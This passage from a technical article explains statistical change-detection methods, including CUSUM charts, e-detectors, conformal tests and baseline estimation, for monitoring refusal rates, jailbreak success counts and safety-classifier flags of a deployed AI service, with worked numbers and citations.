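For 500 runs of 200 prompts at ρ = 0.50, the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.08, so a value above about 1.13 is evidence of extra variation at the 5% level.

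The spread can also change while the rate stays the same, for example if jailbreaks start to succeed in bursts. Weiß (2024), in *Stein EWMA Control Charts for Count Processes*, builds a chart for this from an identity that holds for binomial counts with mean μ:

$$(n-\mu)\,\mathrm{E}[X(X-1)]=\mu\,\mathrm{E}[(n-X)X].$$

If X is a binomial count out of n with event probability p, then (1 − p)E[X(X − 1)] = pE[(n − X)X]. The chart estimates both sides from smoothed averages of X, X(X − 1) and (n − X)X, and plots their ratio. The ratio stays near 1 for binomial counts and rises above 1 when they become more variable.

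### Charts that are slow to notice a fall

With 100 prompts, a 5% success rate and, for simplicity, independent runs, the usual three-sigma limits for the number of successes are 5 ± 6.5. The lower limit is negative, so the np-chart can only raise an alarm at 12 or more successes. Its average run length, the mean number of runs until an alarm, is 234. If the success rate falls to 3%, perhaps because the test harness has broken and some prompts no longer reach the model, the average run length grows to about 21,000, so alarms become rarer after the change.

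A chart is ARL-unbiased if its average run length is longest at the baseline rate, so that on average it detects any shift in the rate, up or down, sooner than it gives a false alarm. Morais, Wittenberg and Cruz (2023) construct such a chart in *An ARL-Unbiased Modified np-Chart for Autoregressive Binomial Counts*. A count outside the limits always raises an alarm, and a count exactly on a limit raises one with a fixed probability, set separately for the lower and upper limits. The designer chooses these two probabilities so that the average run length is longest at the baseline rate and exactly equals the intended value there.

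For the 100 prompts and a run length of 370, the limits are 0 and 13. A count of 0 raises the alarm with probability 0.29 and a count of 13 with probability 0.53. A fall to 3% takes about 73 runs to detect, and a rise to 7% about 60. The same principle applies to autocorrelated counts, but the run lengths must be calculated from the transition probabilities. Designers can balance in the same way a pair of CUSUMs, one for rises and one for falls, using a Markov chain that tracks the last count and both sums.

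Some teams will dislike an alarm that depends on a random number, because two identical logs can lead to different decisions. Without the random number, they have to accept a run length somewhat off target. For most purposes this does little harm, and it is a much less serious problem than lacking a working lower limit.

### Fixed prompts and new requests

Binomial thinning describes n units that persist from one period to the next, such as a fixed set of test prompts, or a fixed panel of accounts in which one counts how many had a flagged message each day. The units should also have similar rates, which is doubtful for jailbreak prompts. Suppose ten of 100 prompts work half the time and the other 90 never do. The average count is 5, as before, but with independent runs the variance is 2.5 instead of the binomial model's 4.75. Limits from that model would be too wide, so false alarms would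 be rarer than planned and detection slower. If the system gives the same answer to each prompt every time, the count stays constant, so any change in it is real and no chart is needed to detect it.

Hourly refusals in live traffic are another matter. The requests refused last hour are gone, so there is nothing for α to act on. The number of requests also varies, and 30 refusals are 10% of a quiet hour's 300 requests but 1% of a busy hour's 3,000. A regression model suits this better. In the binomial INARCH(1) model, another of those that Weiß describes, the previous share of ones sets the rate for the next batch. He keeps the batch size fixed, but it is easy to let it vary:

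$$X_t\sim\mathrm{Bin}(n_t,\,q_t),\qquad q_t=a+b\,\frac{X_{t-1}}{n_{t-1}}.$$

The long-run rate is a/(1 − b). With a = 0.006 and b = 0.4, it is 1%, and after an hour with 2% refusals the model expects 1.4%. If a change raises a to 0.015, and with it the long-run rate to 2.5%, the expected share after such an hour is 2.3%. The score of a batch is

$$X_t\ln\frac{q_t^{(1)}}{q_t^{(0)}}+(n_t-X_t)\ln\frac{1-q_t^{(1)}}{1-q_t^{(0)}},$$

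where the superscripts 0 and 1 mark the rates before and after the change. Ten refusals in 400 requests then score 1.4, and 25 in 1,000 score 3.5. The refused share is 2.5% both times, but the larger batch provides more evidence. Since the scores use conditional rates, the e^h bound from the earlier sections carries over if a and b are right. An exact run length is harder to obtain, because it depends on future traffic, so the operator has to simulate a typical pattern of batch sizes.

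With b = 0, the batches are independent and only their sizes vary. *Adaptive Resources Allocation CUSUM for Binomial Count Data Monitoring* (Hu, Mei and colleagues, 2022) applies this model to positive COVID-19 tests, where the number of tests in each region changes daily. The method also decides where to send the next tests. A safety team with a limited budget for test prompts could do the same. When single outcomes are available, the risk-adjusted Bernoulli CUSUM avoids the need for batch sizes. Hospitals use it to monitor surgery, and *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) implements it. Each patient has a predicted probability of a bad outcome, and the chart is used to detect a change in the odds that is common to all patients. For an AI service, the prediction would be each request's normal chance of refusal.

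When logs record refusals but not the number of requests, the usual substitute for a binomial model is a Poisson model, which has no upper limit on the count. Weiß (2017) fitted the Poisson form of INARCH(1) to nine years of monthly counts of large strikes in progress. The estimates amount to an average of 1.81 new strikes a month, with about 64% of strikes continuing into the next month. He then considered CUSUM charts for the model, and Yontay (2011) studied CUSUM for a related Poisson model based on thinning. For refusals, a Poisson model should be a last resort, because a rise in the count could come from more traffic rather than a higher refusal rate.

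### A CUSUM test for finished series

The name CUSUM also refers to a test on data that are already complete. *Change-point analysis for binomial autoregressive model with application to price stability counts* (Sheng, Liu and Kang, 2024) develops such a test for the binomial AR(1) model. For each k, the test compares the estimates of p and ρ from the first k counts with those from the whole series, and gives the difference more weight when k is larger. The test statistic is the largest weighted difference over all k. If it is too large for a series with constant p and ρ, the test indicates a change in at least one of them, and a second procedure estimates the number and times of the changes.

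The example data are monthly counts, over 132 months, of how many of 17 European countries had inflation below 2%. Earlier researchers fitted a binomial AR(1) model to only the first 84 months because the financial crisis made the later months unsuitable.

The test's significance level applies to a single analysis of one finished series. If a team repeated the test every night on a growing log, false alarms would accumulate. The test is properly used before monitoring starts, to check that the baseline data don't already contain a change.

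## Can false alarms be controlled without a model of the dependence?

The Markov CUSUM and the binomial AR(1) charts keep their false-alarm rate only if their model of the dependence is right. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) presents a method that needs no such model. It requires only an upper limit on the chance of a one at each step, though this is a stronger assumption than it looks.

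### A bet against the baseline

Imagine a gambler who doubts that the refusal rate is still 1%. A bookmaker who believes in the 1% sells tickets that pay 100 dollars per dollar staked if the next request is refused. The gambler stakes a fraction λ of their money on a refusal and keeps the rest. Each request then multiplies their money by

$$L_t = 1+\lambda\Big(\frac{X_t}{p_0}-1\Big),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

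With λ = 0.01515, a refusal multiplies the gambler's money by 2.5 and an answer multiplies it by 0.985. These are the likelihood ratios that CUSUM already uses in the running example, so a likelihood ratio is a bet. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, show that for a given alternative no other bet has a higher expected logarithm, which is the growth rate of the money when the gambler keeps reinvesting it.

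At a refusal rate of 1% the expected multiplier is exactly 1, and below 1% it is less, so the gambler can't expect to gain under any stopping rule. Statisticians call a nonnegative process an e-process if its expected value at any stopping time is at most 1. Ville's inequality (1939) then limits the probability of a false alarm. A gambler who starts with $1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α dollars, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%.

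A single bet is a poor monitor, though. Over 10,000 requests at the unchanged rate, the gambler's dollar typically shrinks by a factor of about 10²⁶. If the rate then rises to 2.5%, the gambler needs about 7,400 more requests just to get back to one dollar.

### A new dollar for every request

In the method of Shin and colleagues, the gambler receives a new dollar before every request and starts a separate bet with it. The money in each bet stays in that bet, and the alarm sounds when the total across all bets reaches 1/α dollars.

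Suppose the gambler stops at some time τ, chosen by any rule that uses only the outcomes so far. They have paid in τ dollars, and each of those dollars is worth at most a dollar on average, whatever happened before it went in. Writing M for the total, we get

$$\mathrm{E}[M_\tau]\le\mathrm{E}[\tau].$$

A nonnegative statistic that satisfies this for every stopping rule is an e-detector. Now let the stopping time be the alarm, N. The total is then at least 1/α, so

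$$\frac1\alpha\ \le\ \mathrm{E}[M_N]\ \le\ \mathrm{E}[N],$$

and the average run length is at least 1/α. (If there is a chance that the alarm never sounds, the average is infinite and there is nothing to prove.) The argument is the one behind the e^h bound, with "fair" relaxed to "fair or worse", and it involves no large-sample approximation.

The Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM statistics are again the sum of all the bets and the most successful one:

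$$M^{SR}_t=L_t\,(M^{SR}_{t-1}+1),\qquad M^{CU}_t=L_t\,\max(M^{CU}_{t-1},1).$$

The Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM forms both start at zero. At the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts never raises an alarm later than CUSUM, and Shin and colleagues recommend it whenever the operator can't calculate a tighter threshold for CUSUM. The difference is large for rare outcomes. With 1/α = 29,249 and a rise from 1% to 2.5% that is present from the start, the usual high-threshold approximation gives a detection time of about 630 requests for Shiryaev–Roberts. The exactly calibrated CUSUM takes 527, and a CUSUM that relies on the e^h bound takes about 1,200.

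The looser assumptions delay detection by about 100 requests when outcomes are independent, but false alarms come only about once every 39,000 requests because the total usually overshoots the threshold.

Nobody knows the changed rate in advance, but the gambler can split each new dollar between bets designed for 1.5%, 2.5% and 10% and keep the same threshold, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. Splitting reduces the evidence by at most ln 3 units, which take about 137 requests to make up if the rate rises to 2.5% and eight if it rises to 10%. With the split, the detector also gains on average after a rise to 1.5%, where a bet designed for 2.5% alone would lose money. The share given to each bet has to be fixed before the data arrive, because picking whichever design rate looks best so far does not, in general, give an e-detector.

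Shin and colleagues compared their detector with a CUSUM designed for the true change. They simulated a rise in the rate from 50% to 60%, with a target run length of 500. The CUSUM had the shortest worst-case average delay, 91 observations, and a generalised likelihood ratio chart had the longest, 124. The Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector, which assumed only that the new rate lay between 51% and 99%, did well despite its cautious threshold and detected late changes faster than the CUSUM. These results are encouraging, but a baseline of 50% is far from a refusal rate of 1%, and the simulated outcomes were independent.

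Ramdas adds a guarantee for monitoring that ends at an unplanned time. The probability of a false alarm before any stopping time σ is at most E[σ]/b, where b is the threshold. Suppose a team receives 10,000 requests a day and sets b to 3.65 million, the number it receives in a year. It replaces its model after 30 days on average, sometimes sooner because of what it sees in the log. The probability of a false alarm before the replacement is then at most 8.2%.

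### What "nothing has changed" means here

The proof uses one fact about the data, that the expected multiplier never exceeds 1. For binary outcomes the null hypothesis is therefore

$$\mathrm{P}(X_t=1\mid X_1,\dots,X_{t-1})\le p_0\quad\text{for every } t.$$

The conditional rate must be at most p0 at every step, whatever the earlier outcomes were. The outcomes need not be independent, and the rate may drift, vary with the time of day or depend on earlier outcomes. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the wins and losses of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose chances vary with form and injuries. They assume only that before the change, the team's chance of winning its next game, given its results so far, was never more than 49%.

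The theorem is about conditional rates, so setting p0 to the long-run refusal rate from last month's log does not give a guarantee that holds under every kind of dependence. The two-state Markov stream with a long-run rate of 1% and ρ = 0.20 violates the null hypothesis for p0 = 1%, even though its distribution never changes, because a refusal follows a refusal 20.8% of the time. With a design rate of 2.5%, the multiplier after a refusal therefore averages 1.3, as it did for the ordinary CUSUM scores.

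After every refusal, the gambler can place a bet that gains 30% on average. By a rough calculation, a detector with a threshold of 29,249 would raise an alarm about once every 10,000 requests on this stream. The data do contradict the stated null hypothesis, so the alarms are correct in that sense, but they don't indicate a change.

For rare outcomes, even ρ = 0.05 is enough to cause this.

### Limits that depend on the history

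The crudest remedy is to set p0 to the highest conditional rate, here 20.8%. This preserves the guarantee but makes the detector nearly useless. If the refusal rate rises from 1% to 2.5%, the chance of a refusal after most requests is 2%, far below p0, so a gambler who makes the same bet at every request keeps losing. The gambler would start to win only if more than a fifth of all requests were refused.

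A better remedy is to let both the gambler's bet and the limit on the refusal rate depend on past outcomes. An operator might allow a rate of at most 1% after an answer and 100% after a refusal, which means not betting after a refusal. In a two-state chain with positive ρ, the refusal rate after an answer is p(1 − ρ), which is below the long-run rate p. The 1% from last month's log is therefore a safe limit after an answer for any positive ρ.

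How much this method delays detection depends on the strength of the serial dependence. At ρ = 0.20, a rise in the refusal rate to 2.5% yields 0.0038 units of evidence per request, compared with 0.0062 for a bet that uses the correct Markov probabilities, so for high thresholds the delay is about 1.6 times as long. At ρ = 0.50, the method fails because the chance of a refusal after an answer rises from 0.5% to only 1.25%, barely over the limit, and the evidence drops to 0.0003 units per request.

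Almost all of this loss comes from using 1% where the true figure is lower. If the operator had known at ρ = 0.20 that the rate after an answer was 0.8%, skipping the requests after refusals would have lost less than 0.2% of the evidence. However, a detector that skips these requests misses faults that only make runs of refusals longer. In a log that mixes many conversations, the equivalent is to stop scoring each conversation at its first refusal. Ramdas shows how to account for skipped requests. The detector adds a new dollar only for each request it scores, and the threshold then guarantees an average number of scored requests before a false alarm.

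Betting with the correct conditional probabilities detects shifts fastest and amounts to using the Markov scores from the section on serial dependence, but it requires the model that e-detectors were meant to avoid. A compromise is to add a margin to the model's conditional rates and use the results as upper limits on the true rates. Setting these limits too high slows detection but preserves the false-alarm guarantee, which fails if they are too low.

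### One conversation as one observation

Dependence within a conversation stops mattering if the whole conversation counts as a single observation. Let Y be the share of its turns that ended in a refusal, a number between 0 and 1. Shin and colleagues give a bet for bounded observations of this kind,

$$L_j=1+\lambda\Big(\frac{Y_j}{m}-1\Big),$$

which is valid if the expected share in each new conversation, given all the earlier ones, is at most m. Refusals inside a conversation can depend on each other in any way.

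This approach loses little evidence. Suppose conversations of ten turns follow the two-state chain with ρ = 0.20, and refusals rise from 1% to 2.5%. The best fixed bet has λ = 0.114. It multiplies the gambler's money by 0.89 after a conversation without a refusal, by 2.0 after one with a single refusal and by 3.2 after one with two. On average that yields 0.060 units of evidence per conversation, about 7% less than the 0.064 from scoring every turn with the correct Markov probabilities. In return, the operator no longer needs to know ρ, because the average share of refusals before the rise is 1% whatever ρ is. A poor choice of λ lengthens the delay but does not affect the false-alarm guarantee.

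Using one observation per conversation has other drawbacks. A conversation adds no data until it ends, which delays detection if an update suddenly makes the system refuse everything. A two-turn conversation also counts as much as a 200-turn one, so m has to be an average over conversations rather than a rate per turn, unless all conversations are the same length. The run length is also now measured in conversations, so 29,249 turns amount to a run length of only 2,925.

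The limit also has to hold given earlier conversations, which is doubtful if one person opens fifty in a row to attack the system. After a few bad conversations, the next is likely to be bad as well. Grouping by account solves this if each account enters only once. If the same accounts return every week, an account with many flagged messages one week will probably have many the next, so the limit may again fail given the past. Larger units contain more of the dependence within each unit but leave fewer observations, and no grouping removes dependence that all users share. Grouping is probably still the best default for most deployments, since conversations are a natural unit and their boundaries are already in the log.

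Shin and colleagues illustrate bounded observations with the Cavaliers' winning margin, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They used a threshold that guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms. At that threshold, the Shiryaev–Roberts form detected the team's improvement in March 2015, during the first season after LeBron James returned, while the CUSUM form did not detect it until February 2016.

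### When neither the old rate nor the new one is known

All of these bets need a limit set in advance. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement. Its gambler plays a separate game against every candidate for the baseline distribution and puts a new dollar into each game at every step. The statistic is the smallest total across the games, and the alarm sounds when it reaches the threshold A. At that point no single unchanging distribution explains the whole record well. Because the true baseline is one of the candidates, the statistic can't exceed the total in the true baseline's game, so the average run length is at least A. The next section covers estimated baselines, while this one is about which of these results still hold under dependence.

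Most of the paper, including its general bounds on detection delay and its lower bounds, assumes independent data. The false-alarm proof does not require independence, but it requires a valid bet against each candidate. For bounded observations, the paper's bets are valid whenever the conditional mean is constant, even if its value is unknown. The two-state stream does not meet this condition because its conditional rate jumps between 0.8% and 20.8%.

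An appendix handles that stream directly. The candidates are all the two-state Markov chains whose two conditional rates lie between κ and 1 − κ, for a small κ that the operator chooses. For refusals at 1% and ρ = 0.20, κ has to be below 0.8%. The average run length is then at least A, and the operator doesn't need to know p or ρ. If the change comes late enough for the detector to have estimated the old rates well, the delay is at most (ln A)/I to first order, where I is the evidence per request for a CUSUM that is given both chains.

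This detector also responds to changes in the runs. The Markov CUSUM kept drifting down after the update in the earlier example, which raised the chance of a repeat refusal from 20.8% to 68.8%. With this detector, the same update adds 0.013 units of evidence per request, twice as much as a rise to 2.5% at constant ρ.

The guarantee still depends on a model, since the stream must be some two-state chain, and it would fail if an outcome depended on more than the one before it. The detector is also heavier to run, because in its exact form it keeps counts for every possible starting point, so its memory use grows with the log. Saha and Ramdas add a constant to each bet for their delay proof, and this guarantees an alarm by observation 2A, even if nothing has changed. Their experiments cover only independent data. In one experiment, with A = 1,000, a stream of normally distributed measurements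 shifted by one standard deviation after 500 observations. The detector took 17.3 observations on average to detect the shift, compared with 28.5 for an earlier method based on confidence sequences and 13.8 according to the first-order formula. There is no comparable figure for rare, dependent binary outcomes.

### Conformal tests and the order of the outcomes

Conformal test martingales also work without a known baseline rate. They test whether a stream is exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same outcomes is equally likely. Independent outcomes with a constant rate are exchangeable, whatever the rate.

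The method compares each new outcome with all outcomes so far. Suppose k of the first n outcomes, including the newest, are ones. The method draws a random number between 0 and k/n if the newest is a one, and between k/n and 1 if it is a zero. For an exchangeable stream, these numbers, called conformal p-values, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The gambler bets that they aren't, and a suitable bet makes money when refusals become more frequent, because small p-values then become too common. Starting new bets over time turns this into an e-detector.

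The bets must be based only on the p-values, not on the full data history. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that a martingale that uses the full history is constant under exchangeability, so it could never gain evidence. Shin and colleagues point out that the run-length guarantee still holds under this restriction. According to *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024), validity holds whenever the data are independent and identically distributed, but theory about how quickly such tests gain evidence existed only for toy binary cases.

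Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a log of refusals. In the two-state stream with a long-run rate of 1% and ρ = 0.20, two neighbouring requests are both refused with probability 1 in 480, compared with 1 in 10,000 for two requests far apart. These probabilities would be equal in an exchangeable stream, so constant serial dependence violates the null hypothesis even without a shift.

*Conformal testing* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2021) uses conformal martingales to detect Markov dependence in binary streams whose long-run rate of ones stays at 50%. In the harder of its cases, the chance of a one was 40% after a zero and 60% after a one. The best martingale stayed very close to the likelihood ratio computed from the true transition probabilities, which typically reaches hundreds of millions after 1,000 observations. This is a success for a test of exchangeability, but in a monitor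 for changes it would be a false alarm, because the long-run rate never changed.

The risk that dependence alone will cause an alarm varies with the betting rule. Vovk and colleagues also tried the Simple Jumper, a general-purpose rule, and it performed poorly at detecting the dependence. That insensitivity helps an operator who wants to detect only changes. But the theorem no longer limits false alarms once the stream isn't exchangeable, so the operator would have to estimate their frequency by simulation, which again requires a model of the dependence.

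*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) mentions that permuting a finished dataset makes it exchangeable. An operator can't permute a whole live stream. Shuffling each day's outcomes before scoring them would remove the order within the day, but refusals that come in runs would still make the daily totals vary too much for the whole stream to be exchangeable. Conformal tests are easier to justify on whole conversations from different users, where the order carries less information.

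## What happens when the baseline rate has to be estimated?

So far the running example has assumed a baseline of 1%. A real operator has to count the refusals in an old log, divide by the number of requests and use the result as p0. The conformal tests and the detector of Saha and Ramdas do not need this estimate, but the ordinary and Markov CUSUM charts do.

### When 1% is really 1.2%

Suppose the log gives 1% but the true rate is 1.2%. A standard approximation shows how much more often the +60/−1/320 chart then raises false alarms. It starts from the positive number θ that solves

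$$p\,e^{60\theta}+(1-p)\,e^{-\theta}=1.$$

The average run length is then about

$$\frac{e^{\theta b}-\theta b-1}{\theta\,|\mu|},$$

where μ = 61p − 1 is the drift per request. The number b is the threshold plus an allowance for overshoot, because the last refusal usually carries the sum past 320. With b = 340 the formula reproduces the exact run length of 29,249 at p = 1%.

At p = 1.2%, μ is −0.268, θ is 0.0099 and θb is 3.36. The numerator is 28.9 − 3.4 − 1, or about 24.6, and the denominator is 0.00265, so the run length is about 9,300 requests. As a check, the same steps at p = 1.5% give 2,840 requests, close to the exact value of 2,847.

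The table gives results for this chart and for the 634-point chart, which an operator with 10,000 outcomes a day would use to get one false alarm a year.

| True baseline rate | Run length, threshold 320 | Run length, threshold 634 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 60,000 | 18.9 million |
| 1.0% | 29,249 | 3.7 million |
| 1.1% | 15,800 | 860,000 |
| 1.2% | 9,300 | 241,000 |

At a refusal rate of 1.2%, false alarms planned for once a year come every 24 days. They become so much more frequent because each one requires many refusals close together. It takes at least six to trigger the 320-point chart and at least eleven to trigger the 634-point chart. If each refusal is 20% more likely, six together are about three times as likely.

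### How much baseline data is enough

With n independent outcomes, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Getting it down to 0.1 percentage points at a rate of 1% takes

$$n=\frac{0.01\times0.99}{0.001^2}=9{,}900$$

outcomes. With ρ = 0.20 the variance is 1.5 times as large, so the operator needs 14,850. What matters for rare outcomes is the number of ones, since about a hundred of them give a relative error of 10% whatever the rate. A classifier that refuses 0.05% of requests takes about 200,000 requests to produce a hundred refusals.

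A hundred refusals are too few to estimate the baseline rate precisely. If the true rate is one standard error above the estimate, the run length is 15,800, just over half of what the operator planned. The operator would need about 440,000 outcomes for an error of one standard error to change the run length by only 10%. Collecting them at 1,000 requests a day would take about 440 days, and few deployed systems stay the same for that long.

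Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper‐sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, similarly found that a low baseline rate may require a very large and often unrealistic sample. When it does, they recommend looking for a continuous measurement to monitor instead. For a safety classifier, this could be the score it assigns to each output before a cut-off turns scores into flags.

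They also recommend a Bayes estimator, which combines the data with the operator's prior belief. If the true refusal rate is 0.05%, a baseline sample of 1,000 requests has about a 61% chance of containing no refusals. The plain estimate is then zero, and the first refusal after that would get an infinite score. If the operator's prior belief has the same weight as 1,000 earlier requests with one refusal, the Bayes estimate is instead one in 2,000.

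Lee and colleagues found that estimation error affects the Bernoulli CUSUM more than a Shewhart-type chart of the gaps between ones. A likely reason is that a single short gap involves only two ones, so a rate 20% too high makes such a gap only about 1.44 times as likely. *Head to Head Comparative Study of Control Charts* found the opposite, that estimation error affects the Shewhart chart more than CUSUM and EWMA. The ranking probably depends on the kind of data and chart, and Lee and colleagues' result is more relevant for rare binary outcomes.

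For dependent data, *Properties of the Markov-Dependent Attribute Control Chart with Estimated Parameters* reports that the required sample size varies widely with the two transition probabilities but is generally large. Mousavi and Reynolds assumed a baseline sample large enough to make estimation error negligible, so their run lengths for the Markov CUSUM are a best case.

### The average chart and the chart in use

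The baseline logs of two services could both give an estimated rate of 1% when the true rates are 0.9% and 1.1%. Their charts would average 60,000 and 15,800 requests between false alarms, respectively. The mean of the two, about 38,000, is well above the intended 29,249, yet the second team would get nearly twice as many false alarms as it planned for. An average over possible baseline samples can therefore meet the target while many individual charts raise too many false alarms.

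Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, argue that a chart should be judged by its own run length, given the baseline estimate it uses. They simulated CUSUMs for normally distributed measurements with an intended run length of 100. With 50 baseline measurements, only about half the charts reached 100, and more than a fifth fell below 50. Adjusting the threshold so that the run length averaged exactly 100 across baseline samples made the results slightly worse, because a few very long run lengths had pulled the average above 100 and the adjustment therefore lowered the threshold.

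The statistician Charles Quesenberry found a related effect in Shewhart charts for measurements. Estimated limits raised the average run length but also produced more false alarms after short runs.

### Adding a safety margin

The simplest remedy is to set the threshold as if the baseline rate were higher than estimated. For a fixed chart with independent outcomes, the average number of requests between false alarms falls as the true baseline rate rises. An operator can therefore compute a 90% upper confidence limit for the baseline rate and choose the threshold that gives the intended average at that limit. With 90% confidence, the chart will then average at least that many requests between false alarms.

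The next table shows the resulting thresholds and delays when the estimated baseline rate is 1%. The intended run length is 29,249, the scores stay at +60 and −1, and the rate rises to 2.5% while the sum is at zero. All thresholds and delays except those in the last row are approximate.

| Baseline outcomes | Refusals among them | Upper limit | Threshold | Requests to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
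| 1,000 | 10 | 1.54% | 890 | 1,600 |
| 9,900 | 99 | 1.14% | 390 | 660 |
| 99,000 | 990 | 1.04% | 340 | 560 |
| Rate known exactly | – | 1% | 320 | 527 |

With a hundred refusals, the margin adds about 130 requests to the delay, which seems acceptable. With ten refusals, it triples the delay to 1,600 requests, although recalculating the scores for a baseline of 1.54% would reduce that to about 1,300. If the true rate is 1% after all, the 390-point chart averages about 87,000 requests between false alarms, so most operators who add a margin will see fewer false alarms than they planned for.

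### Setting the threshold by bootstrap

A margin is harder to choose when the chart depends on several estimates at once. Gandy and Kvaløy use the bootstrap, which treats the estimated process as the truth and simulates how wrong an estimate from a sample of that size can be. For a chart of refusals, it works like this:

1. Estimate the baseline rate from the log, and calculate the threshold that would give the intended run length if the estimate were exact.
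2. Simulate a new log of the same length at the estimated rate, and estimate the rate again from the simulated log.
3. Build a chart from this second estimate. Calculate the threshold it appears to need, and the threshold it really needs given the rate used in the simulation.
4. Repeat this about a thousand times, and find the factor by which the threshold must rise to be high enough in 90% of the simulations.
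5. Multiply the threshold from the first step by that factor.

In simulations, the adjusted charts reached the intended run length about 90% of the time, even with only 50 baseline measurements, and took only slightly longer to detect a real shift. The guarantee is approximate and improves with more baseline data. The adjustment failed when the measurements followed an exponential distribution but the bootstrap assumed a normal one. Resampling the actual measurements worked better, particularly with 500 of them.

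The method as published assumes independent observations. If refusals come in runs, resampling single requests from the log would break up those runs and make the estimated baseline rate look more precise than it is. An operator can instead resample whole conversations or simulate logs from a two-state Markov chain fitted to the original log.

### Charts that keep updating their estimate

A self-starting chart needs little or no separate baseline sample, so monitoring can begin almost at once. It scores each outcome using a baseline rate estimated from all earlier outcomes, then updates the estimate with the new outcome. The estimate improves as long as the true rate stays the same.

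After a change, however, the estimate also includes the new outcomes. Suppose refusals rise from 1% to 2.5% after 1,000 requests, and the chart always uses a design rate 2.5 times its current estimate. After about 540 more requests, the estimate reaches 1.52%, and from then on the sum tends to fall again. The example chart needs roughly that long to detect such a rise, so it has a good chance of missing it. If the change comes after 10,000 requests, the sum tends upwards for about 5,400 requests, which is more than enough time to detect the rise.

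Long-running services often estimate the baseline from recent data only, so that it can follow harmless changes. The danger is that it also follows a slow deterioration. Suppose the refusal rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, and the operator estimates the baseline from the last 60 days. The rate doubles in 100 days, but it is never more than about a quarter above the estimate, and the example chart's sum tends upwards only when the rate is at least 64% above the baseline. Alarms would become more frequent, but each would look like an ordinary false alarm. If the baseline were fixed at 1%, the sum would start to climb steadily on about day 64.

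If the chart also estimates the changed rate, the length of the memory affects that estimate too. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) points out that a long memory biases the estimate with data from before the change, while a short one makes it noisy. An error in the baseline is more serious because it undermines the false-alarm guarantee. At a true baseline rate of 1.2%, the likelihood ratios in the example average 1.003 instead of 1.

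A sensible precaution is to run a second chart against a fixed reference, such as the month after the last safety review, and to let people decide when to replace that reference. The updating chart can then detect sudden changes, and the fixed chart can detect slow drift.

### Comparing one rate with two

A generalised likelihood ratio chart treats both the old and the new rate as unknown. For every possible change-point k, it compares how well two separate rates explain the record with how well a single rate does. For independent binary outcomes, the statistic after t requests is

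$$G_t=\max_{k<t}\Big[k\,D(\hat p_{1:k}\|\hat p_{1:t})+(t-k)\,D(\hat p_{k+1:t}\|\hat p_{1:t})\Big],$$

where each p̂ is the share of ones in the stretch that its subscript marks, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the second section.

Suppose the latest 500 requests contain 13 refusals. If the 9,900 requests before them contained 99, a rate of 1%, splitting the record between the two groups gives 4.2 units of evidence for a change, almost as much as the 4.5 the operator would have if the 1% baseline were known exactly. With only 500 earlier requests and five refusals, the evidence falls to 1.9.

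A new rate estimated from only a few outcomes can be extreme, which inflates the evidence for a shift. If the baseline is known to be 1%, a single refusal is best explained by a new rate of 100%, which gives 4.6 units of evidence, and two in a row give 9.2. *GLR Control Charts for Monitoring Correlated Binary Processes* addresses this by putting an upper bound on the estimated rate.

*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves that a generalised likelihood ratio test can keep the chance of any false alarm below a chosen level when neither the old nor the new mean is known. With enough data from before the change, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the length of monitoring. For Markov data, *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (2025) uses a form of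 CUSUM that estimates the old distribution from observed frequencies. For the new distribution, it uses a universal code, a data-compression method that does not require the source distribution to be known.

### Two confidence ranges that stop overlapping

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes a method that also needs no baseline value. It uses confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a range for the unknown rate that is recalculated after every outcome and, with probability at least 1 − α, contains the true rate at every moment. The method computes one sequence forwards from the start of the log and, at each new request, another backwards from the present. Before a change, both ranges should contain the same rate. The alarm sounds when they no longer overlap, because no single rate then fits the whole record.

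The average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, so a guarantee of 29,249 requires an α of about 0.0000171. The delay lasts until the new range is narrow enough to separate from the old one, which must already be narrower than the size of the change. In one of the paper's simulations, the mean of normally distributed measurements moved by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the alarm came 464 observations later.

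In practice, the backward sequence requires independent outcomes, because the usual constructions do not work in reverse on dependent data. In *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023), Shekhar and Ramdas instead start a new forward sequence at every request and raise the alarm when no single rate lies in all the ranges. This generalises Lorden's construction. The average run length is again at least 1/α, which is about twice the bound for the backward version.

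This version allows dependence only if the confidence sequences remain valid. As with e-detectors, runs of refusals can invalidate the usual confidence sequences, so the share of refusals in each conversation is a safer input. The operator can also supply a set of allowed baseline rates, such as all rates up to 1.14%. This formalizes the safety margin and extends the delay guarantee to early changes.

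The choice between this scheme and Saha and Ramdas's detector matters less for large shifts. In their simulations, the repeated confidence sequences took 6.3 observations to detect a shift of two standard deviations, and their detector took 5.2. The gap was much larger for a shift of one standard deviation.

| Method | False-alarm guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Intended run length, with 90% confidence | Representative, independent baseline data |
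| Bootstrap threshold | The same, approximately | Simulated logs that reproduce any dependence |
| Self-starting chart | None from the known-baseline theorems | Operator must simulate the false-alarm rate |
| Generalised likelihood ratio | Capped chance of any false alarm | Threshold from the 2025 theorem, not from CUSUM |
| Backward confidence sequences | Run length of at least 1/(2α) − 3/2 | Independent outcomes |
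| Repeated forward sequences | Run length of at least 1/α | Valid sequences under the dependence present |

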